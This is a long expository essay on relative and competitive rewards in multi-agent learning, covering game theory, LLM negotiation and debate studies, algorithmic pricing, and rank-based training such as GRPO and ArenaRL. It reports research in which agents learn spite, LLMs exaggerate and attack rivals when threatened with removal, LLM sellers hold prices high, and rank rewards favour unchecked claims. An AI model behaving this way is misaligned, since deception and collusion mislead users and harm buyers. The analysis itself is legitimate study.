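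Over three training runs, the agents with low or negative concern for others ate red mushrooms and even orange ones, while the kinder agents ate more green and blue. In control groups of five selfish agents, all ate similar mixtures. The experiment shows that agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn to harm others at a loss to themselves when the reward favours it. It doesn't measure what happens when every agent is competitive, because only one of the five was.

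The same study trained four agents, one of them competitive, in versions of the prisoner's dilemma and two other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents already learned to defect every time, so a competitive reward could hardly make their behaviour worse, which makes games like this a poor test of relative reward. The Cournot market is a better test because ordinary self-interest does much less damage there than is possible. The plants produce more than a cartel would, but still earn about 89% of a cartel's profit.

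### Selection within a population

A training method can be competitive even if the reward is not. Population-based training runs many agents in parallel and replaces those that score poorly with copies of those that score well. An agent can then survive by lowering others' scores.

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used this method with a population of 50, drawing five players for each game. In one game, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns them nothing. Players can also tag each other, which takes one point from the attacker and 50 from the victim.

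If the five players were the whole population, a successful tag would lower the average score of the other four by 12.5 points. In a population of 50, it lowers the average of the other 49 by only 1.02 points, barely more than the attacker loses. Drawing players from a large population therefore removes almost all of the benefit of spite, though it does not make agents help each other.

To encourage cooperation, Wang and colleagues gave each agent a second, small network that added to its reward according to how all five players were doing. They selected the main networks by individual scores and the reward networks by the whole group's score, with all five players using the same reward network in each game. The agents learned to cooperate even though the main networks still competed for selection, so a designer can keep some individual ranking if another part of the system is selected by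 the group's score.

### A negotiation game with three rewards

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) made the most direct comparison between absolute and relative reward in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Two copies of GPT-3.5 negotiated over books, hats and balls that were worth different amounts to each. Each copy then privately submitted a list of items to take. If the two lists did not add up to the items available, both copies got nothing.

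Liao and colleagues trained the model separately with *w* = −1, 0 and 1. In each round, the model played 500 games against itself and then learned to imitate the dialogues with above-average rewards. After up to ten rounds, copies rewarded for their own points had improved from 0.4 to 5.8 points each. Copies rewarded for the total had improved from 0.7 to 12.1 points together, or about 6 each. Scores also rose in games with people, from 0.8 to 4.9 for the model rewarded for its own points, and from 4.6 to 11.6 for the model rewarded for the total and its human partner together.

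The version rewarded for the margin reached more agreements with itself but did not improve against GPT-4, a stronger model. In preliminary games with people, it failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time. In self-play, it had learned to list the items the other player should receive instead of the items it wanted. Two players who make this mistake still submit compatible lists, but neither can reach a deal with a player who follows the rules.

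Spite is not the main reason this agent seems to become no more capable by competing with itself. Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of games with a positive reward. They had also changed the selection rule for this version to keep agreements that earned zero, so the model could learn a bad way of agreeing without ever earning a positive reward.

A relative reward would cause a further problem for better negotiators. Suppose a deal gives one player 7 points and the other 5. Both should accept if each wants points, but if each wants to outscore the other, the second player does better by submitting a list that doesn't match, which leaves both with nothing. Only an exact tie would be acceptable to both, and it would earn them no more reward than no deal.

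### Language models told to beat their rivals

Some language models give up points to stay ahead even without training on a relative reward. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, asked eight models to choose how many points they and another model would receive. One menu had these options, to which the last column adds the weights at which an agent would choose each one:

| Option | Own points | Other's points | Lead | Best choice if *w* is |
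|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| D | −1 | −6 | 5 | above 0.75 |

The models first chose without any information about the competition. They could revise their choice after being told whether they were ahead or behind, and again after being told what the other model had supposedly chosen. Some gave up points to reduce the other model's advantage, while others kept maximising their own score. The points had no consequences and the other model's choices were invented, so the results show how models respond to a described rivalry, not what they would learn from training with a competitive reward.

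In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, discuss a task over several rounds, with access to each other's proposals. In the competitive version, they told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game, that only one of them could win, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. They also told each model to put the task first.

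The tasks were finding answers to difficult factual questions, proposing research on open questions, and writing persuasive essays. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on the factual questions and the share of supported claims in the other two tasks. A language model also rated how often the participants exaggerated, attacked each other, flattered or used inflammatory language.

| Task | Accuracy or factual support, ordinary debate | Same, only one can win | Competitive behaviour, ordinary debate | Same, only one can win |
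|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Research proposals | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

The models did worse at all three tasks, and the drop was far larger where there was no single correct answer. Topic drift also increased sharply in the essay debates. The same models received both instructions, so the drop reflects how they used their abilities rather than a loss of ability. The instructions combined a contest with a threat of removal, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

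### When racing makes agents faster

Competition can also improve absolute performance when agents can get in each other's way. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained small drones to race through gates in simulation and then flew them in a real arena. Each drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, and it lost points for crashes and abrupt manoeuvres.

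They compared this reward with the usual one, which rewards a drone for every bit of progress towards the next gate. They trained drones alone and in pairs with each reward. Drones that trained by racing learned to fly fast, overtake and block. They outperformed drones that had trained alone on progress, especially on tracks with obstacles, and their skills carried over more reliably to the real world.

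This result is compatible with the theory. Blocking can slow a rival, but a drone still has to fly quickly to win, and the 5 points for passing a gate in second place reward progress regardless of who leads. The progress reward used for comparison was also flawed, because it penalised drones for flying away from the next gate even when they had to do so to get around obstacles. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for racing can beat a poor measure of absolute performance. A reward for lap time alone would be a fairer comparison.

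### Who benefits from the harm

Spite in the orchard helps nobody because the fruit rots, but in the market it leads firms to sell more goods at a lower price, which benefits buyers. In the table for the two plants, every increase in *w* from −1 to 1 gives buyers more than it costs the firms, so a competition authority could welcome a reward that an owner would regret. Going from a cartel to ordinary profit-seeking costs the two firms 0.01 in total and gives buyers 0.035. Raising *w* further to 0.5 costs the firms about 0.022 and gives buyers another 0.035.

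The danger to buyers comes from agents that are too good at pursuing their own profit. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning agents with neural networks learned to keep prices high in some runs, and learned this faster than Q-learning agents did.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two sellers offer the same good and buyers choose the cheaper one. Ordinary profit-seeking should then push prices down to a competitive level, close to cost. After ten million rounds, prices had fallen to that level in 25 of 28 pairings of standard learning algorithms. Two language models that set a price every round, and could see their rival's recent prices, kept prices well above it. Models that instead revised their pricing plans periodically, using a summary of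 their own profits, moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other.

None of these sellers aimed to earn more than its rival. With two sellers and *w* = 1, they could not both gain by colluding, since any change that raised one seller's reward would lower the other's by the same amount. But two sellers who want profit have no reason to adopt such a reward together, and with three sellers, two could still cooperate against the third.

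## Repeated games, where unbeatable strategies can cooperate

The two plant managers chose their outputs once, so neither could respond to what the other had done. When the same players meet many times, a strategy can depend on what has happened so far, and an unbeatable strategy no longer has to be wasteful. The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

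### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two players who use it cooperate forever and earn 3 a round each. Against an opponent who always defects, tit-for-tat loses the first round by 5 to 0 and defects in every later round, when both earn 1 a round.

No opponent can build a larger lead than that. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove this with a short argument. Give each move a number, 5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. The opponent's lead in any round is then the opponent's number minus tit-for-tat's number. But tit-for-tat's number is always the opponent's number from the round before, so most of the sum cancels. If *xₙ* is the opponent's number in round *n*, the total lead after *n* rounds is

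(*x*₁ − 0) + (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + … + (*xₙ* − *xₙ*₋₁) = *xₙ*

This is either 0 or 5. An opponent who wants to exploit tit-for-tat a second time must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which gives back the 5 points. In a long match, 5 points make almost no difference to the average score per round, so tit-for-tat is unbeatable on long-run average. Always defecting is unbeatable too. The table shows total points after 100 rounds, with the row player's total first.

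| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 300, 300 | 99, 104 |
| **Always defect** | 104, 99 | 100, 100 |

The total lead in the formula is never negative, so tit-for-tat never finishes ahead of anyone either, as Ueda (2021) notes in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*. Yet it came first in both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, because he ranked programs by total points, not matches won. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the payoffs. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a later tournament with 176 strategies, in which tit-for-tat never came first in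 50,000 repetitions.

### Good ties and bad ties

Two players who use tit-for-tat earn three times as much as two who always defect, but in both pairs the players tie with each other. A purely relative reward is therefore the same in both cases, and gives agents that always defect no incentive to switch to tit-for-tat.

Relative reward can also favour defection slightly. In the table, always defecting beats tit-for-tat by 104 to 99. If the reward is the average margin per round, the advantage is 0.05 and shrinks as matches get longer. If the reward is only for winning, the advantage doesn't shrink, because a 5-point lead wins a match of any length.

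A prize for the higher total rules out cooperation between players who want to be certain of not losing. A player with a lead of less than 5 cannot safely cooperate, because the opponent could defect in that round and every later one. Both players start level, so they defect throughout and earn 1 a round, the same as in a single round.

Discounting has a similar effect. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward that is *t* rounds away by γᵗ, where γ is a number below 1. An agent rewarded for its own points can defect once against tit-for-tat and then cooperate again. This earns 5 and then 0, while cooperating throughout earns 3 and 3. Defecting earns more only if 5 is more than 3 + 3γ, so cooperation holds if γ is at least 2/3. Garrido-Merchán compares this with grim trigger, which defects forever after the first defection. Its punishment is harsher, so a γ of 1/2 is enough to sustain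 cooperation. For an agent rewarded for its margin, no γ below 1 is enough, because cooperating with tit-for-tat earns it nothing, while defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and nothing after that.

In long matches, a small reward for the absolute score would favor high-scoring ties over low-scoring ones. Suppose each agent's reward is its own score minus *w* times its opponent's, as in the previous section. Two agents that tie at 3 points a round then receive 3(1 − *w*) each, while two that tie at 1 receive 1 − *w*, so the higher-scoring tie gives a larger reward for any *w* below 1.

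### Where copying is safe

The cancellation that protects tit-for-tat works in any game where a player's lead equals a function of their own action minus the same function of their rival's action. Duersch and colleagues prove that these games, which economists call exact potential games, are the only symmetric two-player games in which tit-for-tat is unbeatable. The Cournot market with a straight demand curve is one of them.

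In the two-plant market with a unit cost of 0.4, the number for an output *q* is *q*(0.6 − *q*). If a plant starts at 0.15 units and then copies its rival's previous output, its total profit can never fall more than 0.0225 behind its rival's. Its long-run average profit equals its rival's, so the rival's profit is half of the total. The rival therefore maximises its own profit by maximising the total, which means making 0.15 units as well. Each plant then earns 0.045, more than the 0.04 of the ordinary equilibrium. But two copying plants that both start at 0.3 stay there and earn nothing, and a reward based on the margin would not distinguish between the two cases.

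Outside potential games, plain copying can fail even where a more selective imitator is safe. Ueda gives an example that amounts to rock-paper-scissors, except that paper only ties with rock. Against an opponent who repeats scissors, rock, paper, tit-for-tat plays paper, scissors, rock and loses two rounds out of three. A player who copies only after losing would keep playing rock after first copying it, because nothing beats rock in this version.

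*Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (Ueda, 2023) extends the second kind of imitation to more players. In an unexploitable game, every set of actions contains one whose user never scores less than anyone else when all players choose from that set. Ueda proves that copying the best earner after being beaten is unbeatable in these games. In one such game, players contribute to a shared pool. Players who copy this way contribute for as long as everyone else does, so a group of them that starts by contributing continues to do so. The same copying drives Cournot firms to zero profit when they also experiment at random.

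An imitator can be beaten in a Cournot market with three or more firms. Copying someone in a different market is even riskier. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (Ueda, 2025) considers an employee who sets apple juice output by copying a colleague who sets orange juice output. The colleague may do better with the same output because the orange juice market has a weaker rival firm. Plain copying is therefore unbeatable only if each player's payoff depends only on that player's own action, a situation Ueda calls almost nonsensical. The condition is somewhat weaker if the imitator occasionally tries a random action after a loss, because the imitator then needs only one action that always gives the highest payoff. Nobody has yet found a general condition for when a repeated game has an unbeatable strategy.

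### Zero-determinant strategies

Tit-for-tat is one of the zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. A player who uses one forces the two players' long-run average scores to satisfy a fixed linear equation, whatever the opponent does. For tit-for-tat, the equation sets the two scores equal.

This is possible because, over a long match, a player must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, give or take one. Tit-for-tat starts defecting exactly when it has just scored 5 points less than its opponent in a round, and returns to cooperating exactly when it has just scored 5 more, so those two kinds of round must also be equally common, give or take one. Other strategies in the family adjust their probability of cooperating by smaller amounts to enforce other equations.

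An extortionate strategy, for example, can ensure that its user's average payoff exceeds 1 by twice as much as the opponent's does. Its user never falls behind. But if both players use it, each one's surplus over 1 must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so they earn 1 each, as if they had always defected.

*Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) applies such strategies to repeated markets. With two firms, a learning rival facing a zero-determinant strategy moved to a cartel's output, but this did not happen with three. Calling the two-firm result "collusion" can mislead, because by the paper's profit formula both firms then earn about 0.054, roughly half of the 0.111 that each would earn in the ordinary equilibrium.

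In the two-plant market, a rival can restrict its output without either plant earning a cartel's profit. Suppose plant 1 makes either 0.3 units or nothing, and makes 0.3 with probability *q*(0.6 − *q*)/0.09, where *q* is plant 2's previous output. This rule equalises their average profits as long as plant 2 never makes more than 0.6. If plant 2 sticks to one output, its best choice is about 0.127, which is less than its share of a cartel's output. Yet each plant earns only about 0.035, because plant 1 makes 0.3 units two thirds of the time. Plant 2 could earn 0.045 by alternating between 0.3 and nothing, so that the plants take turns as a monopolist, but a learner that adjusts its output in small steps is unlikely to discover this.

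A third firm weakens the incentive to limit output, because it shares the benefit of the higher price. Suppose firm 1 copies the average output of its two rivals, and each rival maximises its own long-run profit. Each firm then makes about 0.133 units, or 0.4 in total. This is the same total that two ordinary profit-seekers would make, which is less than the 0.45 that three would make but well above a cartel's 0.3.

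### Friendly rivals

Tit-for-tat does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other defects in response, and they take turns defecting until another mistake happens. That mistake is as likely to lead to constant defection as to restore cooperation. In the long run, the players average 2.25 points a round instead of 3, however rare the mistakes are.

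Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looked for strategies without this weakness. They call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with its own kind and any opponent who takes advantage of it ends up with less than 3 a round. They call it a rival if no opponent can get a higher long-run average payoff than it does. A friendly rival is both a partner and a rival. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are friendly rivals if nobody makes mistakes. With mistakes, a friendly rival has to forgive accidental defections and punish deliberate ones, even though it can't tell them apart.

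A longer memory makes this possible. Murase and Baek used a supercomputer to count the friendly rivals among all strategies that choose a definite move based on the last one, two or three rounds.

| Rounds remembered | Possible strategies | Friendly rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8 |
| 3 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 7.0 × 10¹² |

One of the strategies with a memory of three rounds, called CAPRI, follows five rules. It cooperates after mutual cooperation, accepts one round of punishment for its own mistake, punishes an opponent's defection once, and returns to cooperation if either player cooperates during a run of mutual defection. In all other cases, it defects. If one of two CAPRI players defects by mistake, that player takes a 5-point lead. In the next round, that player cooperates while the other defects, which cancels the lead, and both then cooperate again.

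These strategies work for any payoffs where mutual cooperation gives the highest total and a lone defector earns more than the cooperator it exploits. The results assume that players do not discount the future and that mistakes are rare. In the shared-pool game, a friendly rival must remember at least as many rounds as there are players. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) describes solutions for larger groups.

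Murase and Baek also simulated populations in which players tend to copy those with higher average scores. Without CAPRI, rivals did well in small populations and partners in large ones. When CAPRI could appear as an occasional mutant, it dominated under almost all conditions. It was much less common in a population of two, where, as in Schaffer's two-player case, selection depends only on the difference between the players' scores, so cooperating with copies of itself gives a strategy no advantage.

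### Whether learning agents find these strategies

The simulations show that CAPRI can spread once someone introduces it, but not that it would arise in a population on its own. Fewer than four in ten million strategies with a three-round memory are friendly rivals. Murase and Baek (2023) note in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* that it was unclear whether friendly rivals would emerge in an evolving population, since most earlier work had studied strategies with a one-round memory.

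Even simple reciprocity is hard for learning agents to find. According to Garrido-Merchán, a policy without memory can sustain only mutual defection, while a single bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat or grim trigger. But memory alone is often not enough. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that several studies found learning agents frequently failing to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Early in training, when the opponent still moves at random, defecting earns an average of 3 points a round and cooperating earns 1.5. This helps explain the failures, because both agents can learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate.

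In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues found a way around this with a method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). Each LOLA agent models its opponent and accounts for how its own actions will change what the opponent learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that ordinarily trained agents defected continuously, while the LOLA agents, to the researchers' surprise, rediscovered tit-for-tat. A follow-up method from 2022, M-FOS, lets agents influence an opponent's learning without an explicit model of how the opponent behaves.

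LOLA agents try to maximise their own points, so they benefit from teaching an opponent to reciprocate. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gives such an agent 2 more points a round, but it doesn't increase the reward of an agent rewarded only for its margin over its opponent.

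## Ranking attempts that cannot affect one another

Developers often train a language model by having it attempt the same task several times and rewarding the better attempts. The model writes each attempt without seeing the others, so no attempt can make another one worse. As with the pickers in separate orchards, spite cannot increase an attempt's reward, which removes the cause of Schaffer's paradox.

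### When a prize for rank works as well as pay for output

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied prizes among workers who cannot affect each other's output, eight years before Lazear's work on sabotage. In their model, a worker's output is an average level μ, which the worker chooses, plus luck. The effort needed to reach μ has a cost to the worker, *C*(μ), measured in money, and each further unit costs more than the one before. If the firm sells each unit for *V*, the efficient choice is to raise μ until the effort for the next unit would cost *V*. Workers make this choice if the firm pays them *V* for each unit.

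The firm can instead pay a prize *W*₁ to the worker with the higher output and *W*₂ to the other, whatever the margin. Let *g*(0) be the amount by which an extra unit of average output raises the chance of winning when the two workers are level. Each worker then raises μ until

(*W*₁ − *W*₂)*g*(0) = *C*′(μ)

where *C*′(μ) is the effort cost of the next unit. The firm gets the efficient output by choosing a gap between the prizes that makes the left side equal to *V*. For example, suppose that *V* is 1, effort costs μ²/2, and luck has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A prize of 1.89 for the winner and 0.11 for the loser makes both workers produce 1 unit on average, exactly as a wage of 1 per unit would.

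Lazear and Rosen add that a tournament is the better choice when it is cheaper to observe who produced more than to measure how much each worker produced. The same may be true of travel plans, if a judge finds it easier to pick the better of two plans than to score each one.

Later work suggests that ranking is well suited to several attempts by one model. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that tournaments do better than individual contracts when a large random shock hits all workers alike, and worse when there is no such shock. The difficulty of a task is a shock of this kind, because a hard question lowers the score of every attempt. *The Allocation of a Prize* (Dubey and Sahi, 2009) found that when contestants are evenly matched, a prize for the top performer produces more output than a prize shared in proportion to output. When they are unevenly matched, the weaker one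 gives up and the stronger one can relax. Attempts by the same model at the same task are as evenly matched as contestants can be.

Unlike a worker, an attempt does not choose how hard to try. One policy generates all the attempts, and training makes the winning ones more likely. This still pushes the policy towards whatever beats its current attempts, much as each worker tries to beat a rival whose effort is already fixed.

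### From scores to ranks

A common method for this kind of training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a program or a judge gives each attempt a score *r*. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt, which *ReMaRL* (2026) writes as

*A* = (*r* − average score in the group) / (standard deviation in the group + a tiny constant)

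The constant only prevents division by zero. Training makes every word or other action in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Like PPO, GRPO limits how far each update moves the policy, and it can also penalize the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy.

GRPO's advantage is relative but not rank-based, because it depends on the gaps between the scores. ArenaRL, the method that Zhang and colleagues built for travel plans and research reports, uses only the order. It numbers *N* attempts from 0 for the best to *N* − 1 for the worst and gives each the reward

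*r* = 1 − rank/(*N* − 1)

It then standardises these rewards within the group, as GRPO does with scores. Here are both calculations for a group of four attempts:

| Score | GRPO advantage | Rank reward | Rank-based advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.53 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.4 | −1.07 | 0 | −1.34 |

The best attempt stands out much more under GRPO. With ranks, it would get the same advantage if it had scored 0.61.

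Adding the same amount to all four scores would not change the result of either calculation. Training reinforces an attempt only if it beats the group's average, however good or bad the group is, as *GRRM* (2026) points out about GRPO. Judging attempts this way does less harm than it did to the two plants, because here an attempt can get ahead only by scoring higher. The standard also rises as the model improves, as it does in self-play.

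### An agent ranked against its own past

Ranking a single agent against itself is older than GRPO. In *Ranked Reward* (2018), Laterre, Cohen and colleagues wanted the benefits of self-play for puzzles that have no opponent. Their agent packed boxes into as small a bin as possible, and a perfect packing scored 1. The program kept the agent's last 250 scores and rewarded a new packing with +1 if it beat a chosen percentile of those scores, for example the 75th, and −1 if it fell below. Ties got +1 or −1 at random, since an agent that always earned +1 for a tie would have no reason to improve, but a perfect packing always earned +1.

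With ten boxes, the agent learned faster and scored better than an agent rewarded with the score itself, at all three thresholds tested (the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles). The best packing in two dimensions scored 1, and the next best scored 0.96. Laterre and colleagues suggest that this gap was too small for the agent to learn from directly, whereas a ranking turns it into the difference between +1 and −1. The 75th percentile gave the fastest training, but the 50th did better on puzzles with 20 to 50 boxes.

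When puzzles differ in difficulty, an agent that packs an awkward set of boxes well can still fall below the threshold. Laterre and colleagues tried having the agent play the same puzzle several times, but this did not help, probably because their puzzles were about equally hard. GRPO and ArenaRL avoid this problem because they compare only attempts at the same task.

### Tournaments between travel plans

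Zhang and colleagues turned to ranks because they found that individual marks stop being informative as a model improves. The marks for a group of good plans might all lie between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge, a language model, marks the same plan again, the mark can change by about as much as the plans' marks differ. GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which turns this noise into large updates.

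Ranks alone do not solve this, because they have the same spread in every group. Even if eight plans are equally good, one gets an advantage of about 1.5 and another gets about −1.5. Ranking helps only if the judge is better at comparing two plans than at scoring one on its own. ArenaRL's judge compares each pair in both orders, so that any bias toward the plan that comes first cancels out.

Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for 8 attempts and 120 for 16. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried tournaments with fewer comparisons on travel planning, starting from a small Qwen3 model that had learned to imitate a stronger model's plans. The win rate is the share of untied comparisons in which two judges preferred the trained model's plan to a fixed plan from a strong commercial model.

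| Tournament | Comparisons for 8 attempts | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 16.4% |
| Each attempt against one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

In the Swiss system, attempts meet others with the same record of wins and losses. In double elimination, an attempt drops out after two defeats. The seeded tournament first compares each attempt with a reference attempt, which the model writes by always choosing the most likely next word. The judge's scores from this round determine the seeds for a knockout, where the top seed meets the bottom seed so that the best attempts don't eliminate each other early. The seeded tournament performed almost as well as comparing every pair, with half the comparisons.

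With 16 attempts per group, the seeded tournament raised the win rate on travel planning to 41.8%, while GRPO stayed at the starting model's 16.4%. On research tasks, ArenaRL reached 64.3% and GRPO 25.2%.

These comparisons differ in both how attempts are scored and what the judge sees. ArenaRL showed its judge the whole attempt, including the model's reasoning and its use of tools such as maps and web search, whereas the judge that marked attempts for GRPO saw only the final answer. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, helps to separate the two effects. It tested Pref-GRPO, which ranks attempts by comparing every pair but shows the judge only the answers.

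| | Basis of the reward | Travel planning | Research tasks | Valid research answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO | Marks for answers | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| Pref-GRPO | Ranks of answers | 32.2% | 47.3% | 96% |
| ArenaRL | Ranks of whole attempts | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

Ranking the answers alone accounts for about 16 of the 25 points by which ArenaRL beats GRPO on travel planning, and for 22 of the 39 points on research. The rest presumably comes mostly from letting the judge see the whole attempt, since the knockout format did no better than comparing every pair.

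The research win rates leave out tasks on which the model produced no valid answer, usually because it ran out of space. GRPO's 25.2% therefore covers only 17 of 100 tasks, and its disadvantage is much larger than the win rates suggest.

One of the two judges in these tests, Qwen3-Max, was also the judge in training, so the models may have learned its preferences. Human evaluators agreed with the judges' verdicts in 73.9% of cases. DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 difficult research tasks, provides better evidence because a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the reports. GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and ArenaRL 37.6. ArenaRL also raised the average on three public writing benchmarks from 72.2 to 80.3, while GRPO reached 73.6. In these experiments, training with a reward that contained no information about absolute quality still improved absolute quality.

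### What a rank leaves out

ArenaFlow keeps ArenaRL's tournament but also has the judge identify the steps that decided each comparison, since a rank alone doesn't show why an attempt won. If an attempt ranks above the average, training gives its decisive steps up to twice the usual advantage. Steps that decided a late round count for more, because they helped to beat a stronger attempt. The judge also writes down useful strategies, such as checking whether a ticket to a scenic area includes the cable car. The program adds the most relevant ones to the model's instructions for later tasks.

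Zhang and colleagues trained both methods without the initial phase of imitation. ArenaFlow won 55.4% of comparisons on travel planning and 69.1% on research tasks, while ArenaRL won 35.9% and 54.7%. ArenaFlow used only 3% more calls to the judge. Its win rate on travel planning fell to 41.2% without the stored strategies and to 48.6% without the extra credit for decisive steps. Most of the improvement over ArenaRL therefore depends on what the judge writes down during the tournament, which is not included in a ranking alone.

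### Tournament-GRPO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, tested a similar idea on research reports with a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrote eight reports for each question, and a larger model judged them against a list of criteria for that question. In the simplest version, the eight reports are compared in a knockout tournament, and each earns a point for every win. The program can repeat the knockout with new pairings and add up the points. It then rescales the totals so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0, and adds a point to each report that uses the required format.

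This rescaling can exaggerate small differences. In one training example, two reports on how to study poor sanitation in South African housing both addressed the question and followed the format. The first was better organised and more specific about whom to interview, while the second contained odd phrases such as "Queenship and Reliability". The first got the maximum tournament reward and the second got none.

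Yang and colleagues tried ten settings, varying the number of repetitions and whether they compared reports in pairs or in groups of four. The table shows scores on DeepResearch Bench after one and two passes through the training data. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that standardises each criterion separately.

| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall mark | 38.60 | 32.14 |
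| GRPO, a mark for each criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO, a mark for each criterion | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Ranks from comparing every pair | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament, worst setting | 41.17 | 46.04 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The best tournament setting scored more than four points above both its strongest rivals. But Yang and colleagues chose it from ten settings after seeing the results, and ran each setting only once. The average setting was only about one point ahead, and four of the ten scored below GDPO. The setting that came last after one pass came first after two, so either the settings suit different stages of training or much of the variation is chance. GDPO's result also shows that marks can work about as well as comparing every pair, if the designer combines them carefully.

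The model that graded these reports had also chosen the winners in training, so Yang and colleagues had another model regrade the reports after one pass. The four tournament versions scored between 38.6 and 43.1, ranking by every pair scored 35.5, and the best version trained on marks scored 33.5. The advantage of tournaments therefore doesn't come only from matching one judge's preferences, though both judges belong to the Qwen family and may share some biases. Repeating the grading three times gave nearly identical scores, which shows that the second judge is consistent but not that a second training run would give the same result.

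The differences were smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a test of medical questions. Models trained with tournaments scored between 51.1 and 52.5, the model trained by comparing every pair scored 51.7, and the best model trained on marks scored 50.6. The untrained model scored 47.3.

### Winning more often with a lower average

Even when attempts cannot affect each other, the strategy that wins more often can have the lower average score. Suppose a model can write either a careful research report that always scores 0.6 or one that includes a striking figure the model has not checked. The risky report scores 0.7 if the figure is right, which happens 60% of the time, and 0 if it is wrong. It therefore beats the careful report in 60% of comparisons, although its average score is only 0.42.

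ArenaRL's rank reward favours the risky report. An attempt's expected reward is its chance of beating another attempt picked at random from the group, counting a tie as half. This chance is 0.1 higher for a risky report than for a careful one, whatever mixture of the two the model writes. Training would therefore eventually make every report risky, and the average score would fall from 0.6 to 0.42. The judge makes no mistakes in this example, and no report harms another.

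The same reward can discourage a risk worth taking. A report that scores 1 with probability 45% and 0.5 otherwise averages 0.725, but it loses to the careful report more often than it wins.

With a third kind of report, there may be no best choice. Suppose the model can also write an even bolder report, which scores 0.71 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. The table gives the chance that the row's report beats the column's, again counting ties as half.

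| | Careful | Risky | Bolder | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 50% | 40% | 60% | 0.60 |
| **Risky** | 60% | 50% | 48% | 0.42 |
| **Bolder** | 40% | 52% | 50% | 0.28 |

A risky report beats a careful one, a bolder report beats a risky one, and a careful report beats a bolder one, as in rock-paper-scissors. A model trained on ranks could go round this cycle, as in the simple self-play described earlier. At equilibrium, it writes a careful report one time in eleven and each of the other two five times in eleven, for an average score of 0.37.

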